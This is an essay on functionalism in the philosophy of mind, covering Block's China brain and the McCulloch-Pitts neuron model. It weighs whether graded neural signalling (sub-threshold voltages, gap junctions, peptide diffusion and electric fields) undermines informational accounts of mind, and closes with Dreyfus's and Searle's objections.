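# Analogue neural signalling and functional accounts of the mind

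## Functionalism and the picture of neurons passing notes

Functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, which consists of its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. The material doesn't matter as long as it plays that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the view with an admittedly simplistic theory of pain. On this theory, pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that the body has been harmed, a wish for the state to end, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, the activity of certain nerve fibres might play this role. If some silicon part of a Martian played it, the Martian would be in pain too.

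Multiple realizability is the idea that one kind of mental state can occur in systems made of quite different materials. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam used it to argue against the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. If pain is a certain kind of neural activity, then a creature without neurons cannot feel pain, however it behaves and whatever goes on inside it, and Putnam thought this implausible.

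Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) uses a vending machine to show how a role alone can define a state. The machine sells Coke for ten cents, accepts nickels and dimes, and has two internal states. In state 1, a dime gets you a Coke and the machine stays in state 1, while a nickel gets you nothing but moves the machine to state 2. In state 2, a nickel gets you a Coke, a dime gets you a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to state 1. These rules are all there is to being in either state, so the machine could be made of cogs or transistors. A list of such rules is called a machine table. In his early version of functionalism, Putnam proposed that a person's mental states are the states in a much larger table, with probabilities in place of certainties.

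Putnam's proposal is a form of computational functionalism, the narrower view that the roles that matter are computational, so carrying out the right computation is enough for a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out that people often confuse two separate claims, that mental processes are computations and that mental states are functional states. Someone could hold that causal roles fix the mind but deny that any computation captures those roles. A looser family of views holds that a mind is a pattern of information processing that can be described without naming its material. Any of these views can be called an "informational account".

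It also matters whether the question is about cognition or consciousness. Cognition is what a system can do, such as remember, recognise a face or draw an inference. Consciousness is what it is like to be the system, if it is like anything. Philosophers call the felt qualities involved, such as the hurtfulness of pain or the look of red, "qualia". Block gives a reason for keeping cognition and consciousness apart. It seems to make sense that two people could be functionally alike even though red things look to one of them the way green things look to the other. It is much harder to make sense of two functionally alike people who hold opposite beliefs about whether something is true. Belief seems to be tied to functional organization in a way that qualia may not be.

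### Logic gates, a stadium and a nation

Most people who think of the brain as an organization of parts picture neurons as simple units that exchange separate, definite messages, like people passing notes. This picture owes a great deal to McCulloch and Pitts's *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), which starts from what physiologists called the all-or-none law. A neuron fires an impulse if enough excitation reaches it within a short window to meet its threshold, and otherwise it does not fire. The strength of the excitation affects whether and when the impulse occurs, but not what the impulse is like.

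That allowed them to treat "neuron 3 fires at time t" as a proposition, true or false, and to count time in steps of one synaptic delay (the pause at the junction between two neurons). In modern terms, each neuron is a logic gate. If neuron 3 needs input from both neuron 1 and neuron 2, it fires at t if and only if neuron 1 fired at t − 1 *and* neuron 2 fired at t − 1. If either input is enough, the "and" becomes an "or", and an inhibitory input supplies a "not".

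McCulloch and Pitts's worked example is an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for only a moment produces a sensation of heat, whereas longer contact produces only cold. In their model, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired in both of the last two steps. From these rules, they built the net gate by gate.

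The calculus also assumed that the number of active synapses needed to fire a neuron never changes, that an active inhibitory synapse blocks firing completely, that the only delay that counts is at the synapse, and that the wiring stays fixed. McCulloch and Pitts did not think that real nervous systems met these conditions. They regarded some changes in responsiveness as depending on continuous shifts of threshold, which they related to electrical and chemical variables. They claimed that one could replace a net with shifting thresholds with a fictitious net that had fixed thresholds and extra loops of neurons, but neither of them took this formal equivalence for "a factual explanation". To make the replacement, they rounded the threshold shift that follows firing to the nearest whole number, on the ground that finer differences have no significance in natural conditions. The original model's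 reason for leaving out continuous variation was therefore an empirical claim, which might be false.

Doubts that the nervous system is digital arose early. The Brains Blog's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* recounts that John von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's notation in 1945 to describe the design of a digital computer. It also recounts that Alan Turing knew von Neumann's paper but still wrote in 1950 that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine". That same year, the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard argued at a conference McCulloch and Pitts attended that neural computation is more analogue than digital.

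The idea of putting people in the place of the units first appears in Dneprov (1961), *The Game*, a short story by a Soviet physicist. A professor seats fourteen hundred young mathematicians in a stadium. Each takes a binary number from a neighbour, does something trivial to it and passes on the result; the narrator only has to cut every number down to its first four digits. The next day they learn that they have translated all but the last word of a sentence from Portuguese, a language none of them knows, into Russian. The professor concludes that machines cannot think. One delegate protests that they had been acting as single "switches or neurons", and that nobody credits a single neuron with thoughts. The professor makes fun of him, but the objection is roughly what a functionalist would say. The mathematicians were acting out the Ural, a Soviet computer, rather than a brain, and they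 passed discrete messages because that is what the parts of a digital computer do.

In 1974 Lawrence Davis used the device against functionalism in a colloquium at MIT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reproduces Daniel Dennett's summary of the case. Davis imagined satisfying any given functionalist theory of pain with a system built from telephone lines and offices full of staff, perhaps inside a giant robot. If the theory is true, the robot is really in pain while the staff do their work.

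The best-known version is Block's, which people often misremember. He begins with a body that looks human but has a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs light lamps inside the head, buttons drive the nerves to the muscles, and a card on a board shows a letter for the system's current state. Little men inside the head watch the lamps and the card, press the buttons and change the card. One man's only job, which rarely comes up, is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card reads G and lamp 17 is on. Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, whom he chose because there were about a billion of them. For an hour, they run the system using two-way radios that link each person to the body and to other citizens, while satellites display the state letter where everyone can see it.

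Each citizen, then, carries out one rule of a machine table, which specifies the output and next state for a given overall state and input. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, as in many retellings, each citizen instead plays a neuron. Everyone has a list of telephone numbers, and anyone whose phone rings calls the people on their own list. They need not speak, because the pattern of calls is what matches the pattern of firing in someone's brain. Block mentions a device with one little man per neuron only in a note, where he says that intuition "seems to founder" on it.

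Block wanted to show that functionalism is too liberal because it grants minds to things that lack them. By stipulation, the nation and its artificial body realize the same machine table as you do. If mental states are machine-table states, the nation has your pains whenever it is in the corresponding states. Yet there is at least a prima facie doubt whether it is like anything to be the nation. Block calls this the Absent Qualia Argument, and he doesn't rely on intuition alone to support it. He admits that a lump of grey tissue is intuitively no more plausible as a seat of feeling than a crowd of little men. But we know that brains have qualia, because we have both, and we have no such knowledge about the nation. Its builders also set out to mimic us, which explains why the body winces without assuming that the nation has qualia. Block answers the objection that the nation would be far too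 slow by saying that we might meet intelligent beings with whom we could talk only by time-lapse photography, and that their pace would be no reason to deny them minds.

Critics have objected to the scale of the Chinese nation example. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that adequately representing the mind's complexity would take at least 10^30,000,000 homunculi, far more than any population. The textbook chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism* objects that a program at the level of neurons would be ridiculously fine-grained, but still concludes that if the nation has no mental states like ours, almost every variety of functionalism is false. Critics who start from the analogue character of the brain object instead that the neuron-by-neuron version is too coarse.

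### The analogue objection

A discrete quantity takes separate values, as a light switch does. A continuous one can take any value in a range. With that distinction the objection runs as follows:

(1) The note-passing model treats the signals between neurons as discrete messages.

(2) Real neural signals are not, or not only, discrete messages: neurons also influence one another through graded voltages, diffusing chemicals and electric fields.

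(3) So an account of the mind built on the model leaves something out.

(4) What it leaves out matters to the mind.

If all of this is right, the account fails. Hardly anyone would dispute (2) in this modest form. The move to (3) is less secure than it looks, because it depends on how much of the account rests on the model. In Block's case, for example, the machine table lists overall states, inputs and outputs, but not how one neuron affects another. Graded signals inside the head would threaten the case only if they meant that no finite table described the person closely enough.

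The objection depends mostly on (4). Every model leaves things out, and we usually accept this, as we do when McCulloch and Pitts leave out the neuron's shape. The objector has to explain why leaving out graded signals is different, and the explanation will depend on whether the signals are supposed to matter to cognition or only to consciousness. If they matter to cognition, interfering with them should change what an animal or a person can do, and experimenters can look for that change. But if they matter only to consciousness, losing them might never affect behaviour, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle the question.

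The analogue objection does not reinforce Block's argument, although people sometimes put the two side by side. Block grants that the nation is functionally equivalent to you but doubts that it feels anything, whereas the analogue objector doubts the equivalence itself. A functionalist could welcome that doubt. If a nation of telephone callers lacks part of a brain's organization, functionalists don't have to say that it is in pain, so it is no longer a counterexample.

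### Three claims the objection might target

"The brain isn't like that" could deny any of three claims. The first is the biological claim that neurons send one another discrete messages. The second is functionalism, the view that a system's organization fixes its mind, whatever the system is made of. The third is that a digital computer could have the relevant organization. It is a mistake, though an easy one, to infer that the other two claims are false because the biological one is, and a small change to the thought experiment shows why.

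The people can pass notes with decimal numbers on them. Each person now stands for a small patch of a neuron's membrane, and the notes go round once for every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. A note might read −60.00, for a voltage in millivolts. Suppose that, left alone, the patch drifts back towards a resting value of −70, with the gap shrinking at a rate of one tenth of its size per millisecond. The gap is 10 millivolts, so the voltage is falling by 1 millivolt per millisecond, or 0.1 per round, and the person writes −60.10 on the next note. The exact answer for a continuously changing voltage is about −60.0995, so this step introduces an error of roughly 0.0005 millivolts. Other notes can carry the concentration of a chemical in the surrounding fluid, with each person handing some of it on to the people nearby, or a small correction for the electric field, which depends on the voltages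 of everyone in the area. If each round took a minute, one second of brain time would take about a week, but on Block's view of time scales slowness alone is no objection.

In this story, neurons do not send discrete messages. They influence one another by graded amounts, and the crowd imitating them keeps track of those amounts. This does not count against functionalism, because the people still reproduce a pattern of causes and effects that can be described without naming the material. A digital computer could also do the crowd's work, since the notes carry a finite number of digits and go round at fixed intervals.

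The example shows only that the claims are independent. It does not show that a crowd or a computer working like this would have a mind, or even that it would behave like the original for long. The notes truncate each value and omit what happens between rounds. Someone who thinks that a brain's organization includes the exact values of continuous quantities can remain a functionalist and still deny that any digital computer could have that organization. Someone who shares Block's doubts about qualia can reject functionalism regardless of what the notes carry.

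## How neurons actually signal

The second premise of the analogue objection is that neurons influence one another through graded voltages, diffusing chemicals and electric fields as well as through discrete messages. Much of neuroscience has worked with a simpler picture, which Weber (2013), in *Beyond Spikes*, calls the "spike doctrine". Weber quotes a textbook's claim that a neuron's sequence of spikes "contains all the information that is transmitted from one neuron to the next". A spike, or action potential, is a brief voltage pulse of nearly fixed size that travels along a neuron's output fibre. The doctrine gets a good deal right, but following one signal from cell to cell shows where it fails.

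### From one neuron to the next

A typical neuron in the cerebral cortex has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive most of its input, and an output fibre called the axon. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 60 to 75 millivolts negative relative to the outside. An input opens channels in a dendrite's membrane, and ions (charged atoms) flow through them, raising or lowering the voltage there. This voltage change is a graded signal, meaning that its size varies with the strength of the input. It weakens as it spreads towards the cell body, and it adds to any voltage change remaining from earlier inputs.

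*Plasticity-dependent, full detonation at hippocampal mossy fiber–CA3 pyramidal neuron synapses* gives numbers for one well-studied connection. Mossy fibres are axons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and they end on cells called pyramidal neurons. The experimenters stimulated single mossy fibre terminals and recorded from the receiving cell. On average, one spike raised that cell's voltage by 9.6 millivolts, and the rise decayed with a time constant of 134 milliseconds. A single spike made the cell fire only about 12% of the time. If a second spike arrives 50 milliseconds after the first, 9.6 × e^(−50/134), or about 6.6 millivolts, of the first rise remain. If the two effects simply add, the cell is then about 16 millivolts above rest and much more likely to fire.

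Whether a neuron fires depends on the voltage at the start of its axon, where the membrane has a dense concentration of sodium channels. These channels open as the voltage rises. Sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Past a certain threshold, this process sustains itself and produces a full spike. An input that falls just short produces no spike, so this is where a graded quantity becomes a discrete one. The timing of the spike is still graded, since a slightly stronger input reaches the threshold slightly sooner. The threshold also varies, depending partly on how fast the voltage has been rising.

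The axon regenerates the spike along its length, so, as *Dynamic Control of Neurotransmitter Release by Presynaptic Potential* explains, the signal can cover long distances without fading. McCulloch and Pitts's all-or-none law describes this stage well. In *Short-Term Depression of Axonal Spikes at the Mouse Hippocampal Mossy Fibers*, for example, recordings from individual terminals showed either a full response to a stimulus or none. The spikes also became weaker with repeated firing, but this is compatible with the law, which only rules out bigger spikes for stronger stimuli under the same conditions.

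Differences between spikes matter at the terminal, where spikes open calcium channels. Each channel is either open or closed, but a single spike need not open all of them, so a longer spike can let in more calcium. *Dynamic control of presynaptic Ca(2+) inflow by fast-inactivating K(+) channels* reports recordings from mossy fibre terminals in rats, where rapid firing made spikes last up to three times as long. Each spike let in more calcium, and the next cell responded more strongly. *Dynamic Factors for Transmitter Release at Small Presynaptic Boutons* reports the opposite result at the terminals of Purkinje cells in the cerebellum, where rapid firing shrinks the spike, reduces the peak flow of calcium and weakens the output.

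Calcium causes vesicles, tiny packets of transmitter, to fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap between the cells. A terminal can release only whole vesicles, which physiologists call quantal release, but the probability of release varies smoothly with the calcium. Weber cites an estimate that this probability averages only about 30%. Suppose that a connection has five release sites, and that each releases one vesicle per spike with a probability of 0.3. A spike then releases 1.5 vesicles on average, but 0.7^5, or about 17%, of spikes release none.

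The transmitter diffuses across the gap and binds to receptors on the next cell. Some receptors are channels. Each is open or closed at any moment, and the resulting current depends on how many open and for how long. This current produces the graded voltage in the dendrite that begins the next cycle. At the mossy fibre synapse, the response starts about a millisecond after the spike. Other receptors set off chains of chemical reactions inside the cell, which can eventually change which genes are active.

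A neuron's *rate* of firing can be graded even though each spike is a discrete event. People sometimes argue from the graded rate that neurons are analogue. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, the historian of science Matthew Cobb calls the framework of McCulloch and Pitts "complete rubbish" and gives the example of a neuron in maggots that fires more often the more the body stretches. Cobb calls this a frequency code, which the article then describes as "analog, not binary". People passing notes could signal the amount of stretch in the same way, by passing them more often. The example counts against models in which a neuron's whole message is a single yes or no, but it doesn't show that neurons influence each other through anything other than discrete messages.

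### Voltages that never reach threshold

Two papers from 2006 found that, contrary to the spike doctrine, a voltage change too small to trigger a spike can affect other cells in the mammalian brain in ways other than making a later spike more or less likely. Shu, Hasenstaub and colleagues (2006), in *Modulation of intracortical synaptic potentials by presynaptic somatic membrane potential*, recorded from 28 connected pairs of pyramidal neurons in slices of ferret prefrontal cortex. They made the first cell fire with a one-millisecond pulse of current and measured the response in the second. They then repeated this while holding the first cell's voltage 10 to 15 millivolts higher than usual, just short of firing. The response was significantly larger at the higher voltage in 18 of the 28 pairs, with a median increase of 29% among those 18. The increase disappeared when the voltage went back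 to normal.

In the example with five release sites, a 29% increase would raise the average from 1.5 to about 1.9 vesicles per spike. If this came entirely from a higher release probability, the share of spikes that release nothing would fall from about 17% to about 9%. A graded change in one cell would thus have a graded effect on another, but only on average, because each vesicle is either released or not.

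Alle and Geiger recorded directly from mossy fibre terminals in the hippocampus (*Combined Analog and Action Potential Coding in Hippocampal Mossy Fibers*, 2006). They found that small voltage changes caused by inputs to the dendrites travelled several hundred micrometres down the axon and altered how much transmitter spikes released. Physiologists had already seen similar effects in invertebrates (Zbili and Debanne, *Past and Future of Analog-Digital Modulation of Synaptic Transmission*, 2019).

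The effect also occurs in humans. *Membrane potential states gate synaptic consolidation in human neocortical tissue* reports an experiment on brain tissue from patients who had surgery for epilepsy or tumours. The experimenters raised the voltage of one cell by about 20 millivolts before making it fire. Raising it for only 50 milliseconds did not increase the average response of the next cell, but raising it for 200, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds increased the response by 11%, 15% and 19% respectively. Changes of less than about 10 millivolts did not reliably increase the response. Taken alone, these results suggest that the voltage slowly adjusts the strength of a connection rather than carrying a second message alongside the spike.

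Faster and smaller voltage changes can be enough elsewhere. *Analogue signaling of somatodendritic synaptic activity to axon enhances GABA release* (Trigo and Kawaguchi, 2023) found that in the cerebellum of young animals, brief changes of about 10 millivolts, similar to those that ordinary inputs cause, altered the release of an inhibitory transmitter without changing the spike's shape. *What calcium channels remember* (Kaas, Nerlich and Hallermann, 2023) attributes the effect to calcium channels that pass through intermediate states on the way to opening, so that a small voltage change can leave them readier for the next spike. *Membrane Potential-Dependent Modulation of Recurrent Inhibition in Rat Neocortex* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) found that raising a pyramidal neuron's voltage by more than 5 millivolts strengthened the inhibition it causes in its neighbours through an intermediate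 cell. It also made the slower of two kinds of this inhibition start sooner.

Some evidence points the other way. The experiment in *Fluorescence lifetime imaging reveals regulation of presynaptic Ca2+ by glutamate uptake* shifted the voltage of cortical pyramidal neurons up or down by about 15 millivolts for half a second before a spike. This had no consistent effect on calcium in 19 terminals belonging to eight cells. The stimulus was probably not too weak, since a change of that size and length was enough to strengthen transmission in the human tissue. Distance may explain the result, because a voltage below the threshold fades along the axon when nothing regenerates it, and *Axonal Computations* notes that the effect is more prominent near the cell body. The experiment also measured calcium, not release itself. Still, ten of the 28 pairs that Shu and colleagues tested showed no significant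 increase either, and it would be rash to assume that every synapse in the cortex works this way.

In all of these cases, the graded signal still needs a spike to cross the synapse. When Shu and colleagues raised the first cell's voltage without making it fire, the second cell's resting voltage did not significantly change. The note-passing model could accommodate these signals by letting people write a number on each note.

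### Neurons that do without spikes

Some neurons release transmitter without spiking. *Antidromic Analog Signaling* notes that vertebrate photoreceptors release it in a graded way, although most synapses depend on spikes. Signals in the retina travel only a short distance, so it matters less that they aren't regenerated along the way.

The photoreceptors of flies also signal with graded voltages, and researchers have measured how much information they carry, in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. It might seem that a graded voltage could carry unlimited information, because there is always another value between any two. But voltages also vary at random, and this makes very close values impossible to tell apart. In the simplest case, the most that a signal can carry is

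B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second, where B is the range of frequencies it uses, in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. With 200 hertz and a ratio of 31, for instance, the limit is 200 × 5 = 1,000 bits per second.

*Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* gives about that rate for a blowfly's photoreceptor in daylight. The smaller photoreceptors of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* carry just over 200 bits per second. The experimenters found such rates by recording the voltage inside a photoreceptor while repeatedly showing it the same changing light. They counted the part of the response that stayed the same across repeats as signal and the rest as noise.

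*Synaptic high-frequency jumping synchronises vision to high-speed behaviour*, a 2026 experiment on houseflies, reports much higher rates of about 2,500 bits per second in visual neurons and about 4,100 across the synapses between photoreceptors and the next cells. The light in the experiment changed as it does when a fly makes rapid turns. Under these conditions, the synapses shifted towards higher frequencies, up to about 1,000 hertz, which almost eliminated the usual delay. Experiments that use slower or less natural light may therefore underestimate what graded signals can do. Even these rates are finite, as they would be for any graded signal with noise in it.

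Whole nervous systems can work largely without spikes. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, most of which signal with graded voltages. In 2018 researchers found an exception, a smell-sensitive neuron called AWA that fires all-or-none spikes. McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron as a logic gate would fit most of this worm's neurons poorly.

### Signals outside chemical synapses

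A gap junction is a set of channels that joins the insides of two neighbouring cells. Current flows directly between them, with no transmitter and no threshold. A voltage change in the first cell produces a smaller and smoother one in the second, because slow changes pass through more easily than fast ones. *Axonal Computations* points out that even voltages too small to trigger a spike can get through. Gap junctions link particular pairs of cells, so a wiring diagram can include them. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, uses diagrams of the worm's nervous system that show both gap junctions and chemical synapses.

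Volume transmission is harder to diagram because the chemicals a neuron releases diffuse through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptors, often one with which it has no synapse. Neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids, commonly work this way. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne et al., 2023) maps the possible peptide signals in the worm. It counts one neuron as connected to another if the first produces a peptide, the second produces a receptor that responds to it, and the two are close enough together. The map contains 34% of all possible connections with a strict limit on distance and 44% with a looser one, compared with about 2.5% for synapses. The pair of cells called CAN has no chemical synapses, but on this map they have strong connections in both directions with the rest of the nervous system.

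The map shows only which signals are possible. It depends on how far peptides travel, which Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues had to infer. They reasoned that if cells have a receptor, its peptide must be able to reach them. For example, one peptide comes only from neurons in one layer of the worm's main nerve bundle, but its receptor appears in all four layers. The peptide presumably crosses between them. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species*, a 2025 comparison of three related worms, uses the same kind of assumed ranges.

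Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured signals directly. They modified worms so that a focused beam of light could activate a single neuron and so that each neuron glowed more brightly when its calcium rose. They activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of the pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 passed a strict statistical test for a signal. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no reliable signal, and some pairs with only weak and indirect wiring showed a strong one. A simulation built from the wiring diagram predicted the sizes of the responses less accurately than guessing the same size every time would have.

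To find out how much of the difference came from volume transmission, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release peptides and some other transmitters outside synapses. In 53 pairs, about 4% of the 1,310, a signal that passed in ordinary worms was reliably absent in the mutants. They regard 53 as a probable lower bound, because the test would miss any pair that also communicates through synapses. These signals were about as fast as the others, and some took effect in less than a second. Volume transmission can therefore directly set off activity in other neurons as well as slowly adjust how responsive they are.

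It isn't clear how far this carries over to larger animals. The worm is tiny, and Randi and colleagues warn that diffusion may be slower, weaker or shorter-range in a mammal's brain. The modified worms were also unusually inactive, and the experimenters kept them still. Mammals certainly have neuromodulators, chemicals that spread widely and, according to Quanta Magazine, let the brain adapt to new situations over seconds to minutes.

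Weber goes further and argues that chemicals, not spikes, are the basic units of information in the brain. His best evidence comes from zebra finches. When one of these birds hears an unfamiliar song, certain genes become active in some of its neurons. Once the song is familiar, the genes no longer respond, even though the song still makes the neurons fire. This suggests that a record of spikes can miss some of what happens in the cell. But a change in gene activity inside one neuron affects other neurons only if it changes what that neuron sends them, whether by spikes or by something else. The finding is therefore a reason to include the cell's chemistry in an account of how it signals, but not to treat spikes as less basic than chemicals.

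### Electric fields

The currents flowing in and out of neurons also create an electric field in the surrounding fluid, which slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby cells. This effect is called ephaptic coupling. In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011) tested whether it is strong enough to matter. They blocked the synapses in slices of rat cortex with drugs, applied a weak oscillating field, and recorded inside and outside individual pyramidal neurons with up to 12 electrodes. The field changed the membrane voltage by less than half a millivolt, whereas a neuron at rest needs a rise of roughly 25 millivolts to fire.

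On its own, then, such a field cannot make a resting neuron fire. But Anastassiou and colleagues also injected a steady current that made the neurons fire two to four times a second, and in these cells the field shifted the timing of the spikes without changing their number. In their example, an input takes 100 milliseconds to raise the voltage by the 10 millivolts needed to reach the threshold, or 0.1 millivolts per millisecond. An extra half-millivolt from the field therefore makes the spike arrive 5 milliseconds early. Slow fields had the greatest effect. At one cycle per second, a field of 0.74 millivolts per millimetre was enough to bring spikes into step with it, while at 30 cycles per second the field had to reach 5.58 millivolts per millimetre.

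A later review, *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron*, describes these small voltage changes as resulting in spikes. This is misleading because the injected current produced the spikes and the field only changed their timing. The fields were about as strong as those neurons produce in a living brain, but they came from an electrode, and the slices had no working synapses. The experiment shows that fields of natural strength can shift spike timing, but not how much spike timing in an intact brain depends on them.

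More recent work, described in *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (2026), has found that pyramidal neurons in rodent and human cortex synchronise with both slow and fast fields, whereas two kinds of inhibitory neuron mainly follow fast ones. These effects are hard to model because the neurons create the field and the field also acts on the neurons. In *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, Jæger and Tveito (2026) point out that most computer models calculate the two separately and so neglect this feedback. Their model solves for both at once.

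The following table sets these channels side by side. The figures are rough and vary with the type of cell.

| Channel | What carries it | Reach | Speed | Graded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | Ions crossing the axon's membrane | The whole axon, which can be a metre long | About 1 to 100 metres per second | All-or-none, but timing and shape vary |
| Chemical synapse | Transmitter from vesicles | One narrow gap between two cells | About a millisecond | Whole vesicles, with a graded probability of release |
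| Voltage below threshold in an axon | Current inside the axon | Hundreds of micrometres | Travels quickly, though some effects take 200 milliseconds to develop | Yes |
| Gap junction | Current between two cells | Cells in contact | Almost no delay | Yes |
| Volume transmission | Peptides and other diffusing chemicals | Micrometres or more, across much of the head in a worm | Under a second to minutes | Yes |
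| Electric field | Voltage differences in the fluid between cells | Hundreds of micrometres | Effectively immediate | Yes |

### Graded signals and countable parts

The second premise is true. Neurons do influence one another in ways that are not discrete messages, and in the worm and the fly's eye this can be the normal way for a neuron to signal. The evidence is more modest for the mammalian cortex, where spikes carry most long-distance signals and the best-documented graded influences alter how much transmitter a spike releases or when the spike occurs.

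Many graded neural signals consist of a large number of discrete events, so a signal can be graded without being continuous. The fly's photoreceptor is a well-understood example. *How a fly photoreceptor samples light information in time* explains that the light-sensitive part of the cell in a fruit fly consists of about 30,000 tiny tubes called microvilli. When a microvillus absorbs a photon, it produces a small pulse of current called a quantum bump, and it can produce only one at a time. These bumps vary randomly in size and timing, and they add up to the smooth voltage of the whole cell. *Stochastic, Adaptive Sampling of Information by Microvilli in Fly Photoreceptors* describes models that simulate the bumps for three species of fly, add them up and pass the total through a model of the cell's membrane. The resulting voltages closely resemble recordings from real cells.

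Chemical concentrations also reflect counts of particles, and those counts are sometimes small. Suppose a nerve terminal has a volume of a tenth of a cubic micrometre and contains free calcium at 100 nanomoles per litre, both realistic values for a small terminal at rest. Multiplying the volume (10^−16 litres) by the concentration (10^−7 moles per litre) and the number of particles in a mole (6 × 10^23) gives about six free calcium ions. A concentration of 105 nanomoles per litre would correspond to 6.3 ions, which can only be an average over time or over many terminals, since the number present at any moment is a whole number. Even the peptides in volume transmission leave the cell in vesicles and act by binding to individual receptors.

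The numbers for voltage are much larger. In a neuron with a capacitance of 100 picofarads, a typical value, a change of one millivolt takes about 620,000 ions, each of which shifts the voltage by less than two billionths of a volt. Other features of these signals vary continuously, as far as physiology is concerned, such as the time at which a vesicle fuses with the membrane or the position of a molecule in the fluid. The voltage at a given point also depends on where the ions are, not just on how many have crossed the membrane.

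The physiology therefore supports an analogue objection based on graded signals, but a model can have graded signals and still be discrete, as a crowd passing notes with whole numbers on them would be. Someone who objects to discrete models in general has to argue that exact times, positions or voltages make a difference to the mind, and none of the experiments on release, peptides or fields was designed to test that.

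## The view that no informational account of mind can be right

Some critics of functionalism think that a pattern of information processing is the wrong kind of thing to be a mind, so no amount of extra detail would turn a description of the brain's processing into an account of the mind. On their view, you could record every voltage, transmitter molecule and electric field in a brain, reproduce the whole pattern in another system, and still have no mind.

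### Dreyfus's biological assumption

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined the assumptions that led researchers in artificial intelligence to expect success. One, which he called the biological assumption, was that the brain processes information in discrete steps at some level, usually that of neurons, using a biological equivalent of on/off switches. The all-or-none spike seemed to support this assumption.

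Dreyfus accepted that spikes are all-or-none but denied that this makes the brain digital. He thought that whether a device is digital depends on how it represents information, which the hardware alone doesn't determine. In a digital device, each element, such as a single pulse, carries a definite piece of information, whereas in an analogue device a continuous quantity carries it. Suppose that a neuron fires 40 times in one second and 44 times in the next. The neuron works digitally if each spike is a separate step in the processing, but with the same spikes it works as an analogue device if only the 10% rise in rate matters to the cells downstream.

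Dreyfus was right that all-or-none spikes don't show that the brain is digital. But a crowd could use the same code as the brain, just as it could use the code of the stretch-sensitive neuron in maggots, so his point leaves open whether a crowd could do what a brain does.

Dreyfus's opponents could argue that even an analogue brain obeys physical laws, so perhaps a digital computer could solve the equations that describe it. Dreyfus replied that solving the equations that describe an analogue device is not the same as doing what the device does. The planets move according to certain equations without solving them.

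A simple circuit illustrates what he meant. If two wires carrying 2 and 3 milliamps join into one, that wire carries 5 milliamps, so an engineer can use the junction to add. A computer that simulates the junction works with numbers for resistances and voltages. It processes information about the circuit, whereas the circuit itself processes the 2 and the 3. But one of the numbers the computer produces is 5, which is the total the engineer wanted. The computer has therefore done the junction's job if that job was to add, but not if it was to carry a current.

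### Water pipes and storms

John Searle applied a similar distinction to minds in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the paper that introduced the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook to answer questions written in Chinese. His answers would satisfy a native speaker, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the program should simulate the firing of each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain.

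In response, Searle imagined the man operating a huge set of water pipes and valves, in which each connection stands for a synapse in the speaker's brain. When a question arrives, the man follows the rulebook to open and close the right valves, and eventually an answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He added that the man could in principle memorise the whole layout and do the "firings" in his imagination. According to Searle, the pipes copy the formal pattern of neural firing but not the brain's causal powers, by which he meant its ability to produce mental states.

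This argument relies on our intuitions about a very strange system, and Block had already admitted that it is at least as counterintuitive for grey tissue to have a mind. Searle's other argument is harder to dismiss. Nobody expects a simulated fire to burn anything or a simulated storm to make anyone wet, so Searle sees no reason to expect a simulated brain to understand anything.

As David Chalmers pointed out in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), some properties depend only on how a system's parts causally interact, so a simulation that reproduces those interactions has those properties too. Calculating is one of them. The calculator app on a phone simulates a plastic calculator, and it really does calculate, giving 56 when you type 7 × 8. Being wet is not such a property, so a simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet.

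Searle therefore needs a further premise, that minds are like storms in this respect. But functionalists can't assume that minds are like calculators. Drawing an inference looks more like calculating than like raining, but it is much less clear whether being in pain does.

The word "simulation" also covers several relations, which Kanai and Ma (2026) try to separate in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. A system *simulates* another if an observer can read its states as standing for the other's states. It *implements* a computation if its own states change as the computation requires, whatever the input. It *realizes* the computation if those states are also real causal divisions in the system rather than groupings an observer picked. It *duplicates* the other system only if it reproduces the material as well. A computer running a model of a brain would not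 duplicate the brain, but on their view only realization matters for consciousness, so anyone who denies that the computer is conscious must say what organization it lacks.

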